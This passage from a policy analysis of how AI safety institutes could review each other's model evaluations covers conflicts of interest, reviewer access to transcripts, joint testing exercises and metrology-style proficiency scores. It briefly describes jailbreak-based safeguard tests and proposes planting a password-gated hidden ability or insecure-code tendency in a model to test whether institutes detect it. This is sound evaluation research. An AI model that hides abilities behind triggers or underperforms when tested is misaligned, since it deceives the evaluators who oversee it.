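A skilled reviewer can still be the wrong person for a particular review. Someone who tests advanced models for a government could do similar work for OpenAI or Google. If an institute calls a company's model dangerous, a reviewer who used to work for that company might be too ready to find fault with the test. A reviewer who hopes to work for the company or the institute has much the same problem.

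Such ties already exist in other evaluation work. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a set of tests in African languages designed by the research community Masakhane. The project tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked for OpenAI. Readers need to know about these ties, even though they don't mean that the results were wrong.

The FATF handles reviewers' conflicts of interest through disclosure. AI reviewers would need to disclose theirs too, but that probably wouldn't be enough, because so many candidates would have something to disclose. The members could also bar anyone from reviewing an institute's tests of a company's models while holding shares in that company or within two years of working for it. This would rule out some good reviewers, but the members could still ask them to explain technical points to the team without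 giving them any part in the rating.

Shared tools can create a different conflict, even if nobody has a motive to be unfair. Members have shared UK AISI's Inspect software and Singapore's guides and calculator. If a model solves 20 of a hundred hacking tasks, but the scoring program marks eight of the correct answers wrong because of their format, the institute will report 12. Reviewers who repeat the test with the same program will get about 12 again and may take this as confirmation.

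Suppose two teams each have a one-in-five chance of overlooking a certain fault. If their chances are independent, both will overlook it one time in 25. If they overlook it only when a tool they share hides it, both will overlook it one time in five, and the second team adds nothing. Real cases will mostly fall between these extremes, since two teams with the same software can still read the transcripts differently.

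A reviewer who knows Inspect can understand another institute's logs at once, whereas learning an unfamiliar system might take up much of a short visit. So the members should not ban shared tools, but each review team should include at least one person who normally works with something else. That person could mark a random sample of answers by hand before seeing the program's scores.

The most awkward conflict arises when a junior institute reviews the partner that trained it. Kenya's institute joined the joint tests through the institutes that led them, and Adan and colleagues found no document giving it the right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools. If Kenyan officials reviewed Singapore's institute, they might wonder whether a harsh report would affect their place in the next exercise. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research about academics who depend on companies' computing resources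 and feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access. Whether institutes put the same pressure on each other is unknown, and there is no sign that Kenya's has held anything back.

If Singapore instead reviewed Kenya, it might be judging work done with its own platform and guide. Singapore's officials would have little reason to fear Kenya, but they could easily miss faults they had introduced themselves.

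With only ten members, the Network would struggle to avoid all these conflicts. If it copied the FATF and used five assessors and three outside readers, each from a different country, a single review would occupy eight of the nine members not under review, and excluding two members would make the review impossible. The Network would need people from elsewhere, as the FATF does when it takes a reader from another assessment body. The Indian and German institutes might eventually lend some, and universities could supply statisticians, who can check an uncertainty estimate without having tested a dangerous model.

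Someone would also have to appoint the reviewers. A rotating chair who steps aside when their own institute is under review would be better than the United Kingdom, which is the obvious candidate because it coordinates the Network. The United Kingdom helped to lead all three joint exercises, and its institute would be one of the first that other governments wanted reviewed. The chair could also draw names by lot from a list of trained reviewers, after removing those with a conflict of interest. This would prevent a friendly government from volunteering for a particular institute's review, though the chair would have to draw separately for each skill the team needed.

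The partnership that the United Kingdom and Canada renewed in October 2026 shows how closely reviewers' competence can be connected to their familiarity with each other. The two countries will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which the UK government says are meant "to strengthen institutional links and knowledge-sharing". It also describes plans for regular exchanges on evaluation methods. If these plans go ahead, Canadian testers could become better reviewers by running models alongside one of the most experienced institutes, and British testers could do so by learning from Canada's work on languages.

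Institutes that work closely together would also become worse reviewers of each other. A Canadian official who had spent a year in London would know which records to ask for, but would also have friends there and might have helped design the tests under review. Disqualifying every Canadian would be excessive. Most members have some agreement with one another, so a rule that excluded whole countries would leave hardly any reviewers. The restriction should instead apply to individuals. Someone who has worked at another institute, or taken part in a coordinated evaluation with it, should not judge that institute's work for several years, but could review any of the others. The Canadian official could still review the institutes in Tokyo or Paris.

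## What reviewers are allowed to see

Governments differ widely in how much evidence they let each other see. A Canadian tester with the right skills and no ties to the Japanese institute could learn almost nothing if the institute shared only its published report. The table below sorts the forms of access roughly from least to most revealing, using as an example the institute that reported a low risk after a model solved twelve of its hundred hacking tasks. It also covers the stress tests that European countries ran on their nuclear plants in 2011 and 2012.

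| Form of access | What a reviewer of the institute would get | Which reviews include it |
|---|---|---|
| Report by the reviewed body | The institute's own account of the test | All |
| Written questions | Answers on, say, how many attempts the model had | CNS, stress tests, FATF |
| Interviews | Explanations from several testers, which may not agree | IRRS missions, stress tests, FATF; under the CNS, only a group session |
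| Site visit | A look at the laboratory, its equipment and its security | IRRS missions, stress tests, FATF |
| Raw records | Transcripts and logs, including those of failed runs | Stress tests and FATF, as far as the country supplies them |
| Independent measurement | The reviewers' own score on the same tasks | None |

The order is only rough, since a tester who talks freely in an interview may reveal more than a carefully prepared visit.

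### Questions on paper

The CNS relies almost entirely on the first two forms. The national regulator writes the country's report with help from the plant operators. According to the IAEA, a coordinator from outside the country group sorts the other governments' questions by treaty article and circulates an analysis two months before the review meeting. The rapporteur's first draft is due two weeks before the meeting, and the schedule has no second round of written questions after the country answers. A government that gets an evasive answer has to pursue it in the group session, where it faces the delegation the country chose to send.

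The final version of the review lists good practices, challenges and any disagreements within the group. The reviewed country belongs to the group that has to agree on this text. Each group reviews all its countries in less than a week. The rapporteur then summarizes the findings for the full meeting, where the country can reply. Governments cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and did not meet again until March 2023, six years after the previous review.

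Written questions can expose a contradiction or a missing topic, but they are much less likely to expose a regulator's good-faith mistakes. Japan was a party to the Convention when a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. IAEA experts later found that Japan had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites. A regulator that believes such an estimate will put it in the national report, and other governments would need the underlying calculations to see the error. Čavoški (2013), in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, argues that Japan had failed to comply with the treaty, partly because its regulator lacked independence, and that the treaty's monitoring was ineffective. However, one accident cannot show which kind of review would have caught the problem, and an IRRS mission had visited Japan in 2007.

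An AI institute with poor elicitation is in much the same position as that regulator. Its report that the model solved twelve tasks would be honest, and so would its written answers.

### Visits, and who decides what they cover

According to the IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide*, more than eighty IRRS missions, including follow-up visits, took place between 2006 and 2016. The host must accept ten core topics, such as inspection and enforcement, and agrees on the rest of the scope with the agency beforehand. Under the IAEA's *IRRS scope*, a host that wants to exclude some facilities should explain why in detail, and the mission's report must show the exclusion in its title and executive summary, so readers can tell what the mission did not examine.

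The United States has made full use of this freedom. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hosted 20 experts for two weeks in 2010, according to its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (2024). They worked mainly at its headquarters and visited a regional office and two power plants. The NRC thought a full review would be too burdensome, so it limited the mission to operating reactors, leaving out waste, transport and research reactors, among other things. In 2024 its staff considered options ranging from a full review to none, and recommended a mission that would cover radioactive materials but not reactor operation. The commissioners agreed, but in *Staff Requirements* (2025) they told the staff to wait three years before asking for the mission.

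A host cannot choose any scope it likes. NRC staff also considered a mission on new technologies alone, but the IAEA refused because its reviews cover types of facility. Missions last about two weeks whatever their scope. The 12-day mission to China was a full-scope review, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*, so its reviewers had less time for each subject than the team that looked only at American reactors.

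European governments gave reviewers more control in the stress tests that followed Fukushima. Fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part voluntarily. Plant operators first assessed how their reactors would cope with earthquakes, floods, a loss of power or cooling, and severe accidents. National regulators checked and reported on this work. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the regulators' reports, according to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012). The reviewers sent over 2,000 written questions in January 2012 and questioned the regulators in Luxembourg for two weeks in February. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country.

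Each team chose which plant to visit. The organizers asked the regulator to give the team access to all necessary information, subject to security clearance. The regulator could comment on the draft, but the team decided the final text. Each country had some influence over who came, because it had to confirm the team's membership.

The first round of visits covered only one plant per country. Günther Oettinger, then the EU's energy commissioner, pressed for more, as AFP's *Brussels unhappy with Europe nuclear stress tests* (2012) reported, and teams visited another eight. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) puts the total at 23 of the EU's 58 sites, which then had 132 working reactors. The visits were also narrow. At Grafenrheinfeld in Germany, the team gathered information on emergency preparedness and certain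 equipment but did not evaluate the whole plant, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued*.

The stress tests revealed serious problems. In four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Ten reactors lacked on-site instruments to measure earthquakes. It is hard to say how much the visits contributed to these findings, because operators and regulators had already done their own work. The reviewers found one important gap in the reports. Very few countries had provided the analysis the specification asked for of "cliff edges", the points at which a slightly stronger flood or earthquake would make things much worse. A review of documents alone can catch such an omission if the standard clearly demands the missing item.

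All this took a great deal of work, and the Stress Test Peer Review Board called it an exceptional exercise that governments could not repeat often. The AI institutes would struggle to do anything similar every two years, but they could easily copy two of its rules by letting reviewers choose which tests to examine and have the final say on the report.

### Who has to prove what

Even reviewers with generous access will ask for things they do not get. Under the CNS, a country that leaves a question unanswered may attract a critical remark, but it is not rated. Under the FATF, silence can lower a country's rating because the country bears the burden of proof. FATF (2022) tells assessors that if the evidence is missing, they "can only conclude that the system is not effective". The FATF kept the requirement that countries demonstrate effectiveness when it amended the methodology in June 2026.

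The rule matters because the reviewed body controls the evidence. Suppose a government has a file showing that its police rarely pursue professional money launderers. If assessors had to prove the weakness, the government would do best to withhold the file. Under the FATF's rule, a government that withholds it still has no evidence that its policing works, so its rating may suffer as much as if it had handed the file over. Delay doesn't help much either, because when a country misses its deadlines and the review cannot wait, FATF procedures have the assessors finish the report with the information they have.

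The country still chooses what to submit, so it can present its ten best cases and leave out the rest. The FATF therefore tells assessors not to accept a country's assessment of its own risks uncritically, and to consult other reliable sources, preferably several. It also warns them against relying on raw statistics. These precautions help, but they depend on someone outside the government knowing enough to contradict it. They are weaker in AI testing, where often only the institute and the developer know what happened.

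The rule can also be unfair, because it treats a country that does its work well but keeps poor records the same as one that has done nothing. This is less of a problem for an AI institute, since testing software can log almost everything automatically.

### What a reviewer of an AI institute would need

To judge the hacking test properly, reviewers would need six things.

| Evidence | What reviewers could check | What may stand in the way |
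|---|---|---|
| Test items | Whether the hundred tasks resemble real attacks | Hazardous content; contamination |
| Prompts and settings | Whether the institute gave the model a fair chance | Some prompts show how to defeat safeguards |
| Full transcripts | Why the model failed at 88 tasks | Hazardous content; the developer's terms |
| Scoring code | Whether the program rejected correct answers | Contamination, if the code contains the answers |
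| Failed runs | Whether the institute threw out crashes, or also inconvenient results | The developer's terms |
| Agreement with the developer | How long the institute had the model, and who could change the report | The agreement's own confidentiality clause |

Reviewers can easily overlook runs that the report leaves out. Suppose the institute ran the whole test three times, the model solved 12, 19 and 31 tasks, and the report mentions only the first run. Reviewers who asked only for the records behind the published score would find nothing wrong with them and would not see the other two runs.

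Hazardous content is the first serious obstacle. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions about making one and correct answers to compare with the model's. A government may classify this material, and even unclassified tests can be dangerous if misused. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that reports on such tests may themselves draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and proposes three levels of disclosure.

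European governments faced a similar problem in 2011 and kept terrorism and sabotage out of the nuclear peer reviews. A separate group of security experts covered these subjects, comparing methods of protection across the EU without examining individual plants. Similarly, AI reviewers could examine how an institute builds and checks its biological tests without reading the questions. They could find that no biologist had checked the answers, but not that a particular answer was wrong.

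The second obstacle is the developer, because institutes mostly need its consent to test an unreleased model. The Canadian news outlet The Logic reported that eight developers agreed at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to let the British institute check their products before launch, but that the institute then had difficulty getting access. The American institute reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Canadian institute has a memorandum with the Canadian company Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. A company in this position could understandably insist that nobody outside the institute see the model's outputs, because a transcript may show a competitor what an unreleased product can do.

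This makes the FATF's rule on the burden of proof harder to apply. It would be unfair to give an institute a low rating for withholding records it cannot legally show. But excusing the gap would reward institutes for signing strict secrecy terms, because those terms would let them escape review of their most important work. Reviewers could instead mark the result "not shown" and name the party that refused access. Other governments would then know that no outsider had checked the result, and could trust it less without concluding that the institute had done poor work.

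Contamination, the third obstacle, occurs when test items get into the data that developers use to train later models. Suppose the hundred hacking tasks leaked, and a new model had memorized the solutions to 30 of them. If it could solve 12% of the others, it would score about 38 without being any better at hacking than the model that scored 12. A leaked test of safeguards could make a model look safer than it is, because the developer could train the model to refuse those particular requests. An institute that lets a reviewer copy its tasks risks losing a test that took months to build.

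### How much the institutes should share

Two proposals deal with these risks, though both concern information sharing in general, not peer review. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by passing information to the Network, and sorts that information into three tiers. By default, the institutes should share standards, definitions of AI incidents, testing software and lessons about running an institute. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, preliminary research and test results for released models. They should generally withhold pre-release test results, access to unreleased models and companies' proprietary information, though they might share some of this with a trusted ally.

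Thurnherr worries mainly that companies would stop cooperating if an institute spread their secrets. Leaks could also help criminals or rival states, because the techniques that draw out a dangerous ability in a test also work for an attacker. Under this scheme, the evidence reviewers need most falls into the second and third tiers. If institutes shared only the first tier, reviewers could see that an institute had good software and sensible rules, but not whether its testers had used them well.

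By contrast, the Canadian institute's paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute, argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible and withhold only what could enable misuse or spoil a test. They should always state the test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. If the tasks are too dangerous to show, they should explain how they created and checked them, and perhaps provide harmless invented examples.

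The Canadian proposal also distinguishes between audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result, developers would get details of the weaknesses found, and trusted bodies could get sensitive material under suitable controls. Members of the Network could be among those who receive records of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. This would give a foreign reviewer more access than Thurnherr's scheme does by default. But the proposal doesn't address contracts that forbid such sharing, so an institute could accept it in full and still be unable to show a transcript.

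The two proposals are closer than their defaults suggest, because both make the level of detail depend on who receives it. Peer review also needs less sharing than either proposal describes. A review might require five named people to read a file for a week, whereas sending it to the Network gives it to ten governments, which may store it for years. Much of Thurnherr's concern about leaks is weaker for such a review, though a company may still object to even one foreign reader.

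### Ways around the obstacles

Reviewers with security clearance could read classified tests, as planned under the rules for the European stress tests. But each government grants its own clearances and decides whose to accept. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States already share intelligence, so their officials would probably find this easiest. If only those four could review each other's most sensitive work, the reviewers with the best access would also be the reviewed country's closest allies, and countries such as Kenya and Singapore would have to trust their word. As a compromise, a cleared reviewer could examine the dangerous material while the rest of the team examined everything else, and the report could state which conclusions relied on that person's reading alone.

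A reading room at the institute would reduce the risk of leaks and contamination. Reviewers would leave their phones outside, read transcripts on the institute's computers and take out only notes that the institute had checked for hazardous details. They would not have to read every transcript. Suppose a broken tool caused nine of the model's 88 failures. If the reviewers picked 20 failed transcripts at random, they would have about a 91% chance of drawing at least one of the nine. The calculation holds only if the reviewers pick the sample, since an institute that chose the 20 could leave out all nine. The institute should also check the notes only for hazardous details, since it could otherwise use the check to remove criticism.

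A reading room does not change the developer's confidentiality terms. Institutes would have to ask for a clause in each new agreement that lets named reviewers with no conflicts of interest read the records under the same secrecy rules as the institute's staff. Companies would be more likely to accept the clause if all ten members asked for the same wording, because they could not then refuse one institute and get easier terms from another. If a company still refused, an institute without legal powers would have to drop the clause or give up access to the model.

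Cryptographic and hardware-based methods could help a little. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses how companies and outside evaluators could use them to protect their secrets from each other. Similar methods might let reviewers run their own scoring program on transcripts they are not allowed to read and receive only the total. Reviewers could then confirm how many tasks the model solved, but would not learn why it failed at the others.

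The remaining option is to avoid the secret material and watch the institute work on a harmless substitute. Reviewers could bring newly written tasks and a model that anyone can download, so they would need no company's permission. Instead of asking about a pathogen, they might ask how to grow a harmless bacterium, which requires some of the same laboratory knowledge. They could then see every prompt, transcript and failed run, and discard the tasks afterwards. A small institute could manage this in a few days.

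The substitute test would show whether the testers can elicit a model's abilities, score its answers and record the results properly, but not whether the real questions about pathogens are good. The testers would also know they were being watched, so an institute that normally gives a model one attempt at each task might give it ten on the substitute. To detect this, reviewers could ask for a list of the institute's real tests that gives the number of attempts, the computing budget and the software version but leaves out the dangerous questions and answers. If the real tests had consistently received much less effort than the substitute, the reviewers could report the difference.

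## Repeating each other's tests

FATF assessors and visiting nuclear regulators mostly judge work they cannot repeat, but reviewers of an AI institute could rerun its tests on the same model and see whether they get the same score. Members of the Network have come close to this in three joint exercises and published the results in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

The members wanted to develop common testing methods, not to check one another. In its summary of the second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim of the third as improving methods,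 "not ranking models". But the published figures show how much competent testers can disagree about the same model, and a review that repeats tests would have to allow for that.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages | Members taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, exam questions | 14, for the exam questions | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |
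| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B; only Mistral Large for hacking | Safeguards against five kinds of harmful request; hacking | Ten | All ten |
| July 2025 | Unnamed: two agents and two AI judges for fraud and leaks, two open models for hacking | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information by agents; hacking | Nine | All except the United States |

### Where the institutes' scores differed

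The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the clearest side-by-side comparison, from the 2024 pilot. American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Llama on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Llama scored 96.4% in the American team's test, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

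The teams then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found the cause. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Few readers of a published score would think to ask about these details. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by more than six points, to 96.2%.

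On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. None of the teams had made a mistake, but governments that each saw only one of these scores would have formed different views of the model.

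For the hacking tests in the second exercise, the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used the same software, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results. The United Kingdom ran a set of 40 hacking tasks called Cybench in English and Korean, and about 13,000 prompts from a French test, ten times each.

Singapore ran the safeguard tests, which used requests about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. Human markers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

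Anyone who wanted to repeat this test would first have to ask which model Singapore used. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but say both have 20–30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That fits Gemma 2, but the downloadable versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion.

The markers did not always apply the same standard. When a model repeated a secret password by accident, the markers working in Chinese counted the attack as successful, but those working in English did not. Canadian staff noticed that one prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers, so up to a fifth may have come from the markers.

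### Automated scores and human scores

In both 2025 exercises, an AI model judged the answers and people then marked the same answers. In February, the judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The judge most often went wrong when the tested model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

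The Japanese figures show how this can change a published score. Staff at the Japanese institute marked one model's answers to 400 prompts and found 81 unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of those 81 and no others. An institute that relied on the judge would therefore have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, rather than 80%. For the other model, the judge flagged 11 of the 30 answers that staff found unacceptable. The real gap may be larger, because staff could see the judge's verdicts while marking and may have deferred to some of them.

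Singapore put the verdicts on a separate sheet for the third exercise, but disagreement was still higher. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 15% to 36% by language for one judge and 23% to 41% for the other. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the averages as about 23% and 28%. It seems likely that agents are harder to judge, but the rise does not prove it, because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The judges were usually more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter. In one task, someone asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both judges classified the request as harmless.

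Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. Markers disagreed about whether an agent leaks a patient's details if it sends them to a doctor without removing the name. Some gave doubtful cases a pass or a fail anyway, while others left them unmarked.

### What changed when testers changed the settings

The United Kingdom, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests in the third exercise. They gave two models, labelled E and F, ten attempts at each task in Cybench and in InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. After a baseline run with common settings, they changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues report the following effects.

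| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is, raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39%; Model F's success rate hardly depended on temperature |
| Limit on the amount of text per attempt, raised from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompts with extra instructions on reasoning | Lower scores on InterCode, at most from 56.5% to 50.8% for Model F and from 67.5% to 62.0% for Model E, but no significant effect in the overall statistical analysis |
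| One tool removed | Slightly lower scores, because the agents found ways around the loss |
| More attempts per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |

Most of these settings mattered less than the testers had expected. The choice of tasks mattered far more. With the baseline prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode but only 10.5% of Cybench. The results may not carry over to stronger models, which might make better use of a larger budget. The published accounts also disagree about which model a higher temperature hurt. It was Model E according to Seah and colleagues, but it was Model F according to UK AISI's summary, a discrepancy that a reviewer with the logs could resolve in minutes.

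Repeating the tests with the same setup would not have exposed some of the faults, which the testers found by reading transcripts. The instructions for one InterCode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Another task required the agent to download a file. Both models failed it all ten times, probably in part because the test computer could not reach a website that opened normally in a browser. The testers searched the logs for signs of such problems and found them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

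The Network does not seem to have published another joint exercise since then. Adan and colleagues had found no fourth one by October 2026. Two members, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, have continued on a smaller scale. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they tested whether agents leak information during 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They too wanted to improve methods and learn from each other.

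### How measurement laboratories check each other

Laboratories that measure physical things have a well-established way to find out which of them measure badly. In a proficiency test, an organizer sends every laboratory the same item, such as a water sample containing a known amount of lead. Each laboratory measures the item without knowing the reference answer, and reports its result and the uncertainty of that result. The organizer then calculates a score:

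E = (x − r) / √(U² + V²)

Here x is the laboratory's result, r is the reference value, and U and V are their expanded uncertainties. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, and gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If E is between −1 and 1, the stated uncertainties can explain the difference between x and r. An absolute value above 1 signals a problem with either the result or the laboratory's claimed uncertainty. Even a competent laboratory will score outside this range about one time in twenty by chance, so a single narrow failure is a reason to investigate but proves little.

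Suppose the sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.3, and a laboratory reports 10.8 ± 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the square root is 0.5, and E is 1.6, so the laboratory fails. If it had reported 10.8 ± 1.0, E would have been about 0.8 and it would have passed. A laboratory can therefore avoid failure by claiming a large uncertainty, so someone also has to check that the claimed uncertainty is reasonable and small enough for the result to be useful.

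National metrology institutes maintain their countries' measurement standards and, like the AI institutes, have no higher laboratory to check them. The American one is NIST, which also houses US CAISI. Since 1999 these institutes have recognized each other's measurements under an international arrangement that rests on two kinds of evidence.

In a key comparison, several metrology institutes measure the same object in turn, such as a set of steel blocks, or measure samples from the same batch. A coordinating institute collects the results, and the participants agree on a reference value, often a weighted average of their measurements. They then publish each institute's name and how far its result was from that value.

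The other is the peer-reviewed capability claim, in which an institute states what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. Experts from other institutes in its region examine the claim, those from other regions can too, and accepted claims go into a public database. The institute must support the claim with evidence, such as its results in comparisons, and show that it has a working quality-control system. If a comparison contradicts the claim, the institute has to fix the problem, accept a larger uncertainty or withdraw the claim.

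An AI institute could make a claim of this kind, such as that it can measure an agent's success rate on hacking tasks of up to eight hours to within five percentage points if it can query the model freely for two weeks. Reviewers could check such a claim much more easily than a general claim to be good at testing AI. They could also accept an institute's claim about hacking and reject its claim about biology.

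In metrology, when a laboratory's result looks wrong, the coordinating institute asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors but does not reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy. If the laboratory finds no error, the result stands. In 2024, the AI institutes instead compared scores, opened each other's logs and corrected the code until the results agreed. This was a sensible way to improve their methods, but it does not show whether Singapore would have found its own error alone, which a foreign government needs to know when Singapore tests a model without partners. In a proficiency test, every institute would have to submit its score and logs before seeing anyone else's.

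### Two institutes and one model

Suppose two institutes each give one model the same hundred hacking tasks and run the whole set five times. The model solves these numbers of tasks:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A | 10 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Institute B | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The standard deviation of Institute A's runs is 1.58. Dividing it by the square root of five, the number of runs, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.71 for the mean, and doubling that gives an expanded uncertainty of 1.41. Institute B's runs vary by the same amount. If B's mean takes the place of the reference value, then

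E = (12 − 13) / √(1.41² + 1.41²) = −0.5

and the two results agree. With only five runs, a statistician would multiply by about 2.8 instead of two, which would bring E even closer to zero.

Now suppose B has a different purpose. A wants to know what an amateur could get out of the model, so it uses ordinary tools and allows one attempt at each task. B is worried about a well-funded criminal group, so it supplies better tools and allows several attempts. B's runs now produce 22, 19, 21, 18 and 20 solved tasks, with a mean of 20. The uncertainties are the same as before, but E is −4. Both institutes counted correctly, kept their logs and followed their plans. NAAIMES allows evaluators to vary elicitation with their purpose.

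The reading test in the pilot is a real example of this. The teams did not define the "±" beside their scores, but on the mathematics test the figures match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so doubling them should give the expanded uncertainty. If the same holds for the reading test, doubling gives an American score of 82.7 ± 0.6 and a British score of 73.3 ± 0.8, and E is 9.4. On the mathematics test, Singapore's first score would have given an E of about −3.3 against the American one, and its corrected score about −0.1. The American and British mathematics scores give an E of almost exactly 1. If the published "±" were already an expanded uncertainty, that E would be 2, a clear failure. The members would therefore have to agree on what "±" means before scoring anyone.

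They would also have to report the right kind of uncertainty. Both institutes in the example used the same hundred tasks, so only the variation between runs matters. If they had instead reported their uncertainty about the model's success on new hacking tasks, the expanded uncertainties would have been about 6.5 points for a score of 12% and 8 points for a score of 20%. E would have shrunk from −4 to −0.8, and a large difference in elicitation would have been mistaken for chance. The "±" figures in the pilot seem to be of this broader kind, so an E of 1 may understate how serious the difference between the American and British mathematics scores was.

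An institute also needs several runs to estimate how much its results vary. On 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The main results on safeguards in the second exercise, and on fraud and leaks in the third, came from a single run in each language. Seah and colleagues point out that a two-point difference in their pass rates is about three tasks.

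Metrologists avoid disputes like the one between A and B by defining exactly what they are measuring. A steel block 100 millimetres long grows by about a thousandth of a millimetre with each degree of warming, so two careful laboratories that measured it at different temperatures could reject each other's results. Metrologists therefore state its length at 20°C. The AI institutes could similarly fix the prompts, tools, number of attempts and token limit. But an institute that follows another's procedure has not shown that it can elicit a model's capabilities on its own.

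A proficiency test for AI institutes would therefore need two rounds. In the first, every institute would use identical settings, and any E outside −1 to 1 would point to a fault in running or scoring the test. In the second, each institute would get the same staff time and computing power and try to get the highest score it could without cheating. If one team reached 40% and another 12%, the members would know that the second team had missed something, because the first had got a higher score from the same model.

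### The missing reference value

In the example, Institute B's score stood in for the reference value, so E could show that the institutes disagreed, but not which of them was right. The organizer of a test for lead in water can know the reference value by weighing the lead before adding it, but nobody can set the hacking ability of a company's newest model to a known level.

The nearest equivalent is a model with a planted property. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. An organizer could measure the ability with the password, find that the model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and send the model to the institutes without the password. An institute that reported 12 would have failed to bring out ability that the organizer knew was there. The organizer could also plant a tendency, such as writing insecure code for one customer, and see which institutes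 noticed it. Planting a harmless ability, such as solving puzzles in an invented computer language, would avoid the obstacles of secrecy and company consent.

But a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to bring out than one a model acquired in ordinary training. Institutes that expected such tests might get better at finding passwords without getting better at testing real models. Planting an ability requires full access to the model's inner workings, so the organizer would probably have to use an open model, while governments worry most about companies' strongest closed models. The 40 tasks are also only what the organizer managed to measure, and a skilled institute might get the model to complete 45. Each model could be used for only one round, because the answer would soon spread, and whoever built it could not take the test.

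The institutes could instead use a consensus value, as metrologists often do. This works reasonably well for steel blocks because laboratories can measure length by different methods that are unlikely to share an error. But AI institutes share software, tasks and judges. If they had all run the InterCode task with the wrong file name, they would have agreed closely on a score that was too low.

A consensus reference value can also penalize the best tester. The pilot's three reading scores averaged 77.8. The American score was 4.9 points above that average and the British score 4.5 points below, so the team that got the most out of the model would have been furthest from the reference value. An institute that feared a bad score would have reason to put less effort into elicitation. The members could avoid this by using the highest valid score as the reference, but they would then have to check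 carefully that nobody had reached it by tuning prompts on the scored tasks or letting the model look up the answers.

Real-world evidence would be the most convincing reference, but it comes late and is one-sided. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital six months after an institute had rated the risk as low, other governments would have good reason to re-examine the test. The institute might still have been right about the model it was given. The company could have changed the model before release, or the criminals might have had better tools than the institute had assumed. If no attack was reported, it might be because the company's safeguards worked, nobody tried or the victims kept quiet. By the time the evidence was clear, the institute would probably be using different methods, so other governments would learn little about its current work.

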